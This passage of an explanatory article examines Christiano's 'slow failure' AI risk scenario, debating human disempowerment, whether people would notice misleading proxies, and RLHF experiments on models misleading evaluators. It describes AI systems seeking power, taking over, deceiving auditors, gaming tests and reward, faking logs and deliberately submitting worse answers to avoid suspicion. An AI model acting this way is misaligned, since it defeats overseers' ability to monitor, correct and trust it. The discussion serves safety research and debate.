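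Christiano later said that misaligned power-seeking is the main way the slow failure becomes permanent. A society that has only chosen bad measures can choose better ones once it understands the mistake, even if that takes fifty years, so the loss lasts only if something keeps people from correcting it. Carl Shulman had complained in 2019 that the essay's wording obscured this. A Vox journalist, for example, had read the slow failure as ending in human irrelevance, with no army of robots. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year, but his essay focuses on the period before it.

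Reward-seeking alone may not lead to human disempowerment. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, or the task in front of it. Such a system has no obvious use for power that lasts for centuries. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* expects systems that mainly want to do well in training to keep behaving much as they did there. The commenter considers schemers, which do well in training only to serve some other aim, far more dangerous. Redwood Research still takes seriously the possibility that systems that mainly want to do well in training could lead to human disempowerment, though it admits that its analysis is speculative.

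So the 2026 experiments bear more directly on the claim that systems will exploit the faults in their measures (step 4) than on the claim that people will lose their influence for good (step 8). Step 8 also requires the systems to care about the distant future, which is why the argument about time horizons matters. Short-sighted systems might still block a reform that threatened this month's scores, and next year's systems might do the same if developers trained them in the same way. But unlike systems with long-term goals, they would have no reason to stop developers from training their successors differently, so people could still regain their influence by changing the training.

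## What gets worse in the story, and how badly

People can try to regain influence only if they notice that they have lost it, and readers of *What failure looks like* disagree about what people would notice. Some imagine comfortable people who no longer decide where society is going. Others imagine misery hidden by excellent statistics, or a violent takeover by machines. Christiano's essay gives some support to each reading, and his replies to readers show which parts he meant.

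### Good lives with little influence

In December 2019, a critic writing on LessWrong as Grue_Slinky asked why the slow failure was likely enough to worry about. One commenter imagined a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. From moment to moment, that world would be better than today's, and its people could still have love, honour and justice. But they couldn't direct the resources of the reachable universe, so more than 99% of the future's potential value would be lost. That figure assumes the "total view" in ethics, which adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live.

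The same person had described this view to about six people interested in AI safety, and none of them saw it that way. They found the slow failure convincing as a picture of a world worse to live in than today's.

Christiano's remarks support the more comfortable picture. In another discussion of Part I, he wrote that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth. He still considered the outcome a problem because people also care about "our fraction of influence over the future". The closing sentence of Part I also fits that picture, since it describes human values surviving as one weak force among many.

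People's wealth can grow while their influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows by 30% a year while the share of it that people direct falls by a fifth each year. The resources people direct still grow by 4% a year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). After ten years they direct 48% more than at the start, but their share has fallen from 100% to 11%.

Still, "great lives" is a stronger claim than the text supports. In Christiano's story, corporations extort and steal, and police coerce citizens. A society can get richer on average while many of its members suffer these harms.

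### Misery behind good statistics

Ben Pace's summary is much darker. In his version, people's lives are miserable while the figures look excellent, and nobody builds the new things that the figures record. Giving up the technology would mean living an even more extreme version of Amish life.

Some of the essay's wording supports Pace's reading. Christiano writes that "appear to be prosperous" is one of the easily measured goals the system is optimising. He also puts quotation marks around "own" when he says investors will own shares in the profitable corporations, which suggests that their wealth may exist mainly on paper. But he also writes that people "really will be getting richer for a while", which counts against Pace's reading for that period. Christiano doesn't say what happens to living standards afterwards, so Pace's picture could describe a later stage, though nothing in the essay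 implies that this stage must come.

### The dispute about robot armies

Both pictures leave out the takeover, which Carl Shulman thought the essay's wording obscured. He wanted readers to understand that AI systems would end up controlling or creating the decisive military forces, could then take everything from people even if humanity united against them, and might also kill everyone.

Christiano doubted that talking about robot armies would help. He expected failure to come soon after it became possible, and there are easier ways to defeat humanity than winning a clean war against all of it. If people focused on the armies, they might think unity and stability would solve the problem, when these would only delay it. Shulman replied that AI ends up controlling the means of force either way, and that saying so helps people understand how the story ends.

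They also disagreed about how the trouble would start. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by having them choose actions predicted to lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had described how such a system could take control of the camera. Christiano replied that he had been describing the problem, not forecasting the most likely outcome. He thought focusing on killer robots made people too optimistic, because they would accept solutions that prevented killing but didn't address the deeper problem.

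However, Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about timing, since he expected a takeover perhaps a year later. He called the last sentence of Part I the "worst offender", because it refers to a time when people have spread through the stars. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere (a shell of machines collecting the sun's energy) in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049.

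This concession weakens the case for comfortable powerlessness as a final state, since the closing sentence of Part I is some of the best evidence for it. Comfortable powerlessness is still a plausible description of the period before a takeover. Christiano allows for the same sequence in Part II of *What failure looks like*. He writes that if influence-seeking systems become entrenched, a "rapid phase transition" can lead from the world of Part I to a much worse one in which people lose control completely.

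Donald Hobson expected only minor harm from the clumsy systems in his crime report example, but much worse from highly capable ones. In a comment on Clarke's post, he argued that most easily measured goals leave no room for humans if a system optimises them hard enough. A system that enforces the law might begin with education and reducing lead pollution, but he saw no sharp line between those measures and rewiring people's brains to make them obey. He added that people might live through decades of the slow failure before reaching that end.

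### Four grades of severity

Clarke noticed this confusion in 2020 and set out four possible outcomes.

| Compared with today | What human life is like |
|---|---|
| Much worse | People become vastly less powerful than AI systems and slowly go extinct, as insects do now |
| Worse | Medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds |
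| Better | People keep some influence, but their values are one force among many and they can use only 1% of the resources in reach |
| Much better | People lead fairly worthwhile lives, and the proxies, corrected along the way, capture much of what they value, but much of the universe's potential still goes unused |

Clarke guessed that Christiano had in mind the world where people can use 1% of the resources, but couldn't see why it should be the most likely. Nothing in the essay settles the matter. Clarke suggested looking at institutions that already pursue measurable goals, such as CompStat, the police management system. According to a podcast Clarke cites, New York's reported crime was down 80% one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Even 40% is a large improvement, but other successful policies began at the same time, and Clarke thought CompStat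 might have left cities less safe than they would have been without it. The pressure on academics to publish seemed less harmful. It distorts research, but much important work continues and no replacement is clearly better. Clarke warned that human institutions also have checks, balances and common sense, which AI systems may lack.

Rohin Shah questioned whether proxies would always make things worse. Some American police forces, for example, use prediction software that is biased against people of colour. Shah wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, reject the software if the alternative was human bias, more crime and higher costs. Clarke agreed that the software could sometimes be the better choice, but worried that each such choice would set a precedent for later using more capable systems, whose faults could do more harm.

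### Is it an existential catastrophe?

The philosopher Toby Ord counts human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia as existential catastrophes. Since AI systems don't directly cause extinction in Part I, Clarke concludes that the slow failure counts as one only if people get stuck in the bad outcome, and gives several reasons why they might.

In February 2024, a critic on LessWrong put the chance of an existential catastrophe from the failures described in both parts of Christiano's essay at less than 0.1%. The critic assumed that no AI system could take over alone and that each would probably run less than 1% of the world. The systems would have different goals, and organisations would introduce them years apart. Their failures would then be scattered and uncoordinated, and wouldn't kill isolated peoples in the Amazon who don't depend on modern technology.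 The critic also argued that humanity recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years, and that a permanent dystopia would take a great deal of coordination to maintain.

The critic therefore thought ordinary regulation of particular uses of AI, like the EU's AI Act, was a better remedy for this danger than alignment research. If a company's AI used up so much oxygen that people suffered, an AI journalist would be keen to report it, and there would be a public outcry, lawsuits and time to regulate.

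One reader replied that species usually die out because a more powerful species changes their environment for its own purposes, not because it hunts them down. In this reader's view, outcry and lawsuits would work only while people still controlled the media and the government. Later, AI systems would negotiate among themselves over the use of oxygen. Another reader put the chance of extinction at about 90% and pointed out that humans had nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to. The critic accepted that other readers had more powerful systems in mind and became less confident of any upper limit, but still thought extinction unlikely.

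The estimates range from 0.1% to 90% largely because these people were estimating different things. The critic's assumptions describe an early stage, when courts and regulators still work, and the argument is persuasive about that stage. But Christiano's slow failure comes mainly from systems that do very well at the goals people gave them, rather than from a series of breakdowns, and that success makes regulation harder.

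Another commenter thought that a lastingly poor society should count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The critic objected that the term would then cover everything wrong with the world. One way to draw a line is by how much of the future's value is lost. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance of avoiding an almost worthless future from the value of the future if people do avoid it. Suppose the chance is 80% and the value is 10% of the best feasible value. Removing the risk of a worthless future would add 2% of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Raising the value from 10% to 100% instead would add 72% (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. By this measure, a future in which people live well but achieve only 1% of the potential value is nearly as bad as extinction.

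This result depends on value rising in proportion to resources. Suppose the reachable universe holds 10²⁰ times the resources people use now. If each tenfold increase in resources instead adds the same amount of value, then 1% of the total gives people 18 of the 20 possible tenfold increases, or 90% of the gain. Someone who values resources this way could regard comfortable powerlessness as a mild loss.

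*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses an assumption, called Dichotomy, that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good. Clarke's middle outcomes don't fit this assumption well. A reader of the article found a weaker version more plausible, in which most lasting departures from the best outcomes leave a world less than 10% as good, and so count as existential catastrophes. A future worth 1% of its potential would be an existential catastrophe by that standard.

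How bad the outcome is may also depend on whether the AI systems are suffering or enjoying their existence, which a commenter on *What failure looks like* said mattered a great deal. If the systems controlled 99% of the resources and had good lives, someone who counted their well-being would see a much smaller loss than someone who counted only human well-being.

The losses in the story are lasting, and Christiano expects such losses mainly from power-seeking AI. He thinks that without power-seeking, society might still miss chances to use AI on problems that lack quick feedback, such as improving government. He compares that to the failures of the education system, which he doesn't consider an existential risk.

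### What people could observe

The evidence that would reveal the failure depends on which picture is right.

| What happens | What an ordinary person could see | What a statistician could see | What a later historian could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well but lose influence | A better life, and votes and protests that change less and less | Welfare rising on honest measures, while people direct a smaller share of resources | The last time human decisions changed society's course |
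| Good statistics hide misery | Crime and hardship that the news doesn't report | Official figures that disagree with independent counts | Private letters and local records that contradict the official ones |
| A takeover follows within about a year | Normal or improving life, then violence | Perhaps one set of annual figures, with nothing obviously wrong | A short period of rapid delegation, if any historian survives |

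Independent measurement of welfare helps most in the second case. In the first, the independent figures would match the official ones because people really would be living better. In the third, the figures might be accurate but come too late to be useful.

The colonisation of New Zealand, which Clarke compares with the slow failure, shows how people can lose influence while their living standards rise. The Māori were the only people there in 1769. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and guns were valuable to each tribe because tribes without them suffered terribly in the wars that followed. But the British bought land cheaply, including more than 30% of the country in 1848 for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. By 1872 the British had a great deal of control over the country's future. Someone who measured only the early gains from trade would have recorded progress and missed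 the danger, which was visible in the changing ownership of land. Shah thought the comparison was close to how he would expect this kind of failure to happen.

The spread of farming may have had the opposite effect. Farming communities gained the numbers and military power to displace hunter-gatherers, while their health probably got worse, though researchers dispute some of the evidence from ancient remains. So a group's welfare and influence don't reliably rise and fall together.

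Influence over an automated economy would be harder to map than land. Share registers could show that people own everything, even if the owners' advisers deceive them about how their money is used. A more direct test is to try to change something and see whether it changes. An investor could fund a new hospital and visit the site, and a legislature could ban a profitable practice and check whether firms stop. Small tests can mislead, because AI systems have little reason to resist a reform that barely affects their scores. A reform large enough to threaten those scores would be more informative, but a country competing with its neighbours might be reluctant to try one while its people were getting richer.

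## The objection that people would notice

Many readers of Christiano's essay expect that if AI systems made real outcomes worse, people would notice and would fix or abandon those systems long before losing control. Those who raise this detection objection accept that proxies diverge from what people want (step 4) but deny that the damage could go on for long.

### Dantzig's diet

Grue_Slinky, who criticised the story on LessWrong in 2019, argued from the history of computing that people apply a new method as widely as they can, quickly notice where it doesn't solve the problem they have, and stop using it there. In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to certain problems with many constraints. He later used it to plan his own meals, and the computer's solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. After several more failures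 he went back to common sense. People also still value love, honour and justice, though somebody in 1950 might have feared that they would forget all three in an age of algorithms because nobody can compute them.

Dantzig told the story in 1990, and Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes much of his account. After his doctor told him to lose weight, Dantzig used an IBM 701 computer and data on more than 500 foods to search for the diet that would make him feel fullest on no more than 1,500 calories a day. His proxy for fullness was the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.

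| What the computer prescribed | What had gone wrong | How the Dantzigs found out |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data listed vinegar as containing no water | His wife, Anne, laughed when he read it out |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | The model had no limit on salt | He tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out |
| Two pounds of bran a day | The model had no limit on bran | Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital |
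| Two pounds of molasses a day | The new limit on bran made molasses the next best choice | Anne read the menu and lost patience |

Anne then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds. She had studied the computer's menus and found some good ideas in them, though Grue_Slinky's version suggests she ignored the computer.

The full account mostly supports Grue_Slinky. The Dantzigs caught every mistake within about a day, nobody was harmed, and they got something useful out of the exercise. But limiting bran didn't fix the model, because the next diet replaced it with molasses. The experiment ended well because Anne could plan a diet without the computer, and the model was safe only for someone with the sense to spot a bad diet. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, for example, and when Dantzig asked his doctor why, the doctor said most people had enough sense not to eat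 too much.

All four mistakes were also obvious by dinner time, but a diet can fail in ways that take much longer to show. The economist George Stigler, whose figures provided the first large test of Dantzig's algorithm, had looked for the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements. He knew that the body needs about thirteen minerals, as well as other nutrients, and that scientists had yet to work out many of its needs. A diet that met all nine requirements but lacked some other nutrient might taste good and still make people ill a year later.

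Another reader of Grue_Slinky's post thought the slow failure applied only to a world where AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no real precedent. A further reply pointed out that the early algorithms only made recommendations. Dantzig could read the menu before anyone cooked it, whereas the systems in Christiano's story act by themselves and may do something unexpected before people realise. Dantzig's program also had no model of Anne. A system that could predict her reactions and scored well whenever she approved would never have suggested the vinegar.

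### Would people miss a disaster?

Richard Ngo's version of the objection, from January 2021, starts from the fact that people normally expect a new technology to do much more good than harm, and expect society to stop any use of it that turns out badly. Ngo admitted that the second is less reliable, because plenty of harmful uses continue. But a slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, so he expected unprecedented support for preventing it. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent much smaller risks. Even the biggest companies can do little to resist once politicians and the public turn against them.

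Ngo also expected an automated economy to be easier to inspect than today's, so he concluded that the story requires an extraordinary degree of ignorance. People would have to understand so little that they fail to "notice a disaster occurring", not merely find parts of the automated economy confusing.

The objection that people would notice doesn't depend on Ngo's early assumption that the story was about narrow systems, but is weaker without that assumption. People could notice the damage done by general systems too, but such systems would be better at hiding it.

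*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a more recent, related argument. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. If they are right about the pace, people will have many chances to notice a bad proxy and replace it. But they describe a world without superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually conceived. Christiano now thinks the most dangerous part of the change could take only months, which would leave institutions little time to learn from their mistakes.

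### Cheap training, expensive evaluation

Ngo's best argument, which he made in the discussion below his post, depends on the difference between training feedback and evaluation feedback. Training feedback is the frequent, easily obtained signal that shapes a system. Evaluation feedback is the slower evidence that people use to decide whether to deploy, keep or withdraw the system.

1. Developers need training feedback in enormous quantities, so each piece has to be cheap.
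2. People need far less evaluation feedback, so they can spend much more on each piece. Ngo expected whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, to study the effects of the most powerful systems.
3. People can therefore evaluate many things that they can't afford to train on.
4. A system that has never trained on this evidence has had no practice at gaming it, even if it learned to chase its training score over much longer periods.
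5. People could still end up selecting systems that fool the evaluators, by repeatedly withdrawing those that fail. But each round takes years, so this pressure is weak compared with training.
6. The more the two kinds of feedback differ, the fewer bad motives would lead a system to do well on both. A good evaluation is therefore real evidence of a good motive.

Another participant in the discussion guessed that a piece of evaluation feedback could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a piece of training feedback. Suppose a hospital's AI system learns from doctors' scores of its treatment plans. If each score costs $1 and a proper study of how one plan worked out costs $10,000, then $1 million buys a million scores or 100 studies. A hundred studies are far too few to train the system from scratch, but they may be plenty to show that its patients are dying.

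Ngo made an exception for systems that deliberately deceive their evaluators. But he thought any such system would probably also try to take over the world, which is the fast failure.

Christiano agreed that the distinction was useful but expected the gap to be much smaller. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. At $10,000 each, these would cost the hospital's supplier $100 million, which a large AI company could afford. Developers could also train a model to predict the results of an evaluation, which is often much easier than doing the work itself, and then train the system on those predictions. Developers will look for training methods that produce systems that pass evaluations, because an evaluation is people's best estimate of whether a system does what they care about.

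Ngo and Christiano also had different obstacles to fooling an evaluator in mind. Ngo's fourth and fifth steps treat this as a skill that a system has to learn by practice. Christiano was thinking of systems that already understand the world, including their evaluators. Such a system needs only a motive to use what it knows, and he thought very little data might be enough to select for one. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that understand its auditors equally well. One tries to make patients healthy, and the other tries to make the audit look good. If the second gets a slightly better audit and the hospital chooses it for that reason, that one decision selects the wrong motive.

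The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The late snapshot of o3 mostly followed the grader that scored its work, even against the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. This gives Ngo some support, because a system that pursues only its training score has no obvious reason to fool an auditor whose verdict never affects that score. But the Claude Mythos model submitted a worse answer to avoid looking suspicious to people who might check its work later.

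### One week, one year, a hundred years

Christiano's deeper reply was that the two kinds of feedback differ from each other only in degree, but both differ in kind from what people really want. He illustrated this by imagining developers who train on one-week judgements, evaluate on one-year judgements and care about hundred-year ones.

For example, an AI system might run a city's water supply. After a week, residents can judge the water's taste and pressure. After a year, the city can check the leaks and the bills. But pipes last for many decades, so a system that stops replacing them will save money and may do better on both tests than one that maintains the network. The one-year evaluation will reveal poor water treatment but not neglect of the pipes. The city could extend the evaluation to two years, and even use a little of the new evidence to improve the system, but most of the pipes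 would still be sound.

Ngo's academic disciplines offer a solution to this problem, because experts don't have to wait a hundred years. An engineer who knows how iron corrodes can dig up a pipe in the first year and predict that it will burst in the fortieth. Understanding of means replaces a measurement that nobody can make in time. The engineer can catch the fault even if the system has passed every test of its results, as long as its decisions still concern things engineers understand.

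In Christiano's illustration, people at least know who will judge and when. In reality, he said, people can't cleanly define what they really want. A judgement made after a hundred years would also be worth little if the system had spent those years influencing the judges. So a longer evaluation catches more faults but never makes the score the same as the goal.

### Footage that still looks fine

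Ngo objected that the story requires people to miss a disaster. Christiano's remark to Carl Shulman about videos partly answers this. If developers train AI systems to produce footage that people rate as acceptable, the footage will still look fine after things have gone badly wrong, and the problem will be evident only from facts too complicated for people to grasp.

The footage looks fine because people have selected for it. A visible disaster would lower the ratings, so the systems avoid visible disasters, and the absence of such disasters is then little evidence about anything else. Suppose well-motivated systems produce good footage 99% of the time and badly motivated ones 95% of the time. Good footage multiplies the odds that a system is well motivated by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Passing a different check, which well-motivated systems passed 99% of the time and badly motivated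 ones only 20% of the time, would multiply the odds by almost 5. The objection therefore depends more on whether a bad system would look different than on how much people can see.

However, Christiano can't use this reply to defend the examples in *What failure looks like*. Extortion and theft by corporations and coercion by police would look terrible on film, and the victims wouldn't need an expert to explain the problem. The reply is consistent with these examples only if the crude abuses come first and people manage to stop them, leaving harms that nobody can see. The objection that people would notice is strong against the crude abuses but weaker against the hidden harms. It is hard to judge how likely the hidden harms are, because Christiano gave Shulman no example of a fact that people would need to know and couldn't understand.

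If living standards really are rising, the hidden loss may be a loss of influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could shrink too subtly for people to notice before they have ceded their authority. The paper suggests tracking human control through long-term studies or forecasting methods, to catch the decline before its worst effects. But it also says that researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, and the decline would be hard to track without one.

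### Four stages of noticing

"People would notice" can refer to any of four stages: somebody senses that something is wrong, enough people agree, they find the cause, and then they act. Christiano's essay discusses all four. Clarke gives five reasons why society might get stuck in the slow failure: competition, regulatory capture, ambiguity, dependence on AI, and opposition by the AI systems themselves. Clarke doesn't sort these reasons by stage, but sorting them shows where each would stop people.

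| Stage | What Christiano's essay expects | Which of Clarke's mechanisms gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing that something is wrong | Many ordinary people do, vaguely | Opposition, when systems improve appearances |
| Agreeing that it is wrong | Intellectual elites are honestly unsure | Ambiguity |
| Finding the cause | Populist pushes for reform are badly aimed | Dependence, when people lose the skills to investigate |
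| Acting | States that brake hard fall behind, and AI systems oppose large repairs | Competition, regulatory capture, dependence and opposition |

Christiano grants the first stage, that people would feel uneasy, so anyone who objects only on that ground agrees with him. Opposition is the only one of Clarke's mechanisms that could stop people from sensing a problem at all. Clarke expects appearances to diverge further from reality as AI systems get better at persuasion and the world gets harder to understand.

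Even readers of the essay had trouble with the second stage, disagreeing about whether the slow failure had begun though they were looking at much the same world. At the end of the 2010s, Grue_Slinky saw no particular evidence of it, although companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning. Another reader thought it was well under way and that society had little ability left to achieve anything that people can't measure over a short period. Clarke adds that misinformation can do damage here without convincing anyone of a falsehood, by distracting people who are trying to understand the problem.

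Finding the cause of a problem may also depend on AI. In a 2023 talk, Christiano said that he already had little idea what goes on inside an Amazon warehouse and trusted that somebody did. He didn't think this was bad in itself. But he expected that, even if things went well, very few people would understand the most important fields, and AI systems would do most of the work of detecting and correcting other systems' bad behaviour. A public that had noticed a problem would then have to rely on some AI systems to explain what others were doing.

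Most of the obstacles come at the last stage. In one of Clarke's examples, a police chief realises that the department's prediction software is biased. Dropping it would probably raise the reported crime rate and damage the chief's career, so the department keeps it. Companies that profit from the systems can also lobby against new rules. Clarke mentions that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, and that five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 to weaken European climate laws.

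To illustrate dependence, Clarke imagines researchers discovering that using electricity will eventually make humanity's future worse. Clarke expects that people would look for ways to modify the grid and some would try to discredit the study, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. Giving it up would at least destabilise society and could make war more likely. Clarke suggests that general AI systems might also resist reform directly, by dividing the public's attention between many issues, cutting the funding for research into better AI, or undermining the leaders of a reform movement.

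Rohin Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, said that dependence and opposition are the main reasons he expects society to get stuck, and that the other three factors matter less. Dependence and opposition work mainly by making it hard to act, so the case for the slow failure rests more on that difficulty than on people being unable to see the problem. Even if Ngo is right that nobody could miss a disaster, he still has to show that people could stop one.

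Ngo doubted that fear of falling behind would prevent countries from slowing down, and said that the United States didn't seem very concerned about falling behind China. Christiano thought this was quite high on American policymakers' list of concerns. Ngo also argued that military advantage would depend on a few pivotal technologies, so a country could compete without reorganising its whole society around AI. If governments competed on economic growth instead, he expected them to supervise their companies more closely, which would restrain some of the harmful competition. That seems plausible for addictive newsfeeds, which don't make a country stronger, but less so for an automated factory or weapons designer that outperforms its rivals even though nobody understands it.

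A chain of four stages can fail more easily than any one of them. If society has an 80% chance of getting through each stage, its chance of getting through all four is only 41%. With three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 79%. But the attempts won't be independent if the same obstacle stops each of them, and society may come to rely more on AI between attempts.

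### Warnings and speed

Climate change shows how long people can take to get from one stage to the next. By Clarke's account, scientists didn't reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to it until the 1990s, and individual companies still do better in the short term by burning fossil fuels. Clarke thought people might have acted together sooner if the effects had appeared faster. But AI could also change things so fast that the first serious warning is already a catastrophe. Clarke was very uncertain but leaned towards thinking that faster progress is worse, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. One suggestion was to describe the early warning signs in advance so that people recognize them when they appear.

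Christiano doubts that the warnings would build up steadily. In his talk he listed increasingly serious ways for an AI system to get an undeserved reward, including flattering people, writing code that breaks the tests, creating false logs, and taking control of a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, all the systems together disempower humanity, and nobody can correct the scores. If people would eventually catch and punish everything short of that, then the smaller offences are mistakes, and a capable system will stop making them. People would see the offences become rarer whether the system had learned to behave well or had learned which bad behaviour gets caught. He couldn't say which was more likely.

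But in the same talk he partly conceded the detection objection. If these problems are real, he said, people will probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance. Researchers can deliberately create situations in which a system could cheat without getting caught, instead of waiting for a disaster in the outside world. Such evidence could get people through the first three stages early, while it is still easy to act.

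AI could also improve human judgement at every stage. It could find patterns in millions of complaints, compare official figures with independent ones, trace a harm back to the system responsible, and help legislators draft a remedy. One early reader of *What failure looks like* expected this to solve the slow failure by default. The persuasion experiments are a reason for caution, because people felt they had learned a lot whether or not the claims were accurate. If developers train an assistant on how well informed its users feel, it could make the public more confident without making them better at noticing problems.

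People who noticed the problem could also slow AI progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual AI risk scenarios, points out that they commonly assume this progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. Anyone who tells such a story therefore has to explain why people don't notice the problem, or why they notice but don't act.

### When the objection succeeds

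The objection that people would notice holds if they recognise the harm while they can still manage without the systems that cause it. Suppose a police force's software leads to more murders. If the city still counts murders honestly and enough officers can plan patrols themselves, it will probably notice and switch the software off. The objection can also hold before any harm occurs, if experts understand the systems' methods well enough to foresee it and people keep some of their evidence out of both training and choosing the systems.

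The objection that people would notice fails if bad systems produce the same evidence as good ones, or if people lose influence while their lives improve. It also fails if people see the harm clearly but have become so dependent on the systems that stopping them would do more immediate damage than leaving them on. In that case, better measurement would help only if it came early enough for people to act before they became dependent.

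## Evidence on whether people notice when measures mislead

Soon after *What failure looks like* appeared, readers argued about whether the slow failure should already be visible. Grue_Slinky saw no sign of it in 2019, but thought it should appear gradually, well before AI matched human ability. Grue_Slinky therefore argued that anyone who believed the story needed to explain how capable AI systems had to become before the signs appeared.

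One reader who disagreed conceded that AI still had only a minor economic effect, but counted the concern about biased AI as early evidence, because nobody can measure whether a program that sorts loan applicants is fair. Another pointed to social media. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued, without offering measurements, that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can raise its score by changing its users, since people with extreme views are more predictable. If Russell is right, the change in users is not just a side effect, and it would fit Christiano's story better than the polarisation he compared to a toaster's toast.

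Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, held the strongest view, that proxies had been doing serious damage before machine learning existed and that machine learning had made it much worse. He found it nearly impossible, even on LessWrong, to persuade people by appealing to anything they couldn't measure or make explicit. He asked what people should do next if the failure had already happened.

These readers were mostly comparing impressions of society as a whole, and it is hard to see what could have settled the matter. There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether people who rely on a particular measure notice when it stops reflecting what it stands for, and what it takes for them to notice. Answering that question requires something to compare the measure with, such as an answer key, another set of records or an expert's careful grading.

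### Convincing answers that are wrong

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people. They recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the output came from a model before or after the training.

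The researchers had better evidence than the evaluators. Several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; answers like those that users of a chatbot comparison site preferred | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
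| Questions; arguments like those that earlier evaluators believed | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' work more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the second row, their judgments were less accurate than random guessing. They don't seem to have been careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

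The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. An untrained model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. Its code was also harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on testing, which was the kind of check the training had prepared the model for.

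Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the new programming model.

### A flaw in the experiment itself

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticized the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had set out to build on it, but when they repeated the question-answering training, the models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

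The cause was in the training code, which cut the passages off after fewer than 500 tokens (word fragments), although they averaged about 5,000. Using another AI model to check the shortened passages, the critics found that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, wasn't given the passage at all. The model being trained therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check answers against the passage, so training could reward them only for sounding right.

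Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full passages. The reward still rose during training, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened passages back, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The original result seems fragile. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

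The critics doubt that the experiment shows how strongly the incentive to mislead affects models in ordinary training, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates that incentive. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges often can't check everything either.

The criticism badly weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about people less. The evaluators had the passage in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers from the trained question-answering models. Even before the training, they accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong answers, depending on the task. But they had only three minutes to work with a long passage, and readers without a time limit had got the answers right, so the experiment shows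 only what people miss when they are hurried.

The flawed set-up is also a fair small-scale example of Christiano's worry. A score that contained no information about the truth produced persuasion, while a score based on the full passage produced much more accurate answers. This supports his claim about goals that are hard to measure, but it also shows how much fixing the score can help when somebody can supply the missing evidence.

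The flaw got through peer review at a leading machine-learning conference. It was found because the code was public and someone reran it. An evaluator who saw one answer at a time could hardly have noticed a model that always chose the same letter, because the pattern appears only across many answers.

### Users who liked being misled

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives have much more reason to notice bad advice than evaluators in an experiment, who risk only a few dollars. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the AI's, or lead users to act against their own values. To protect privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

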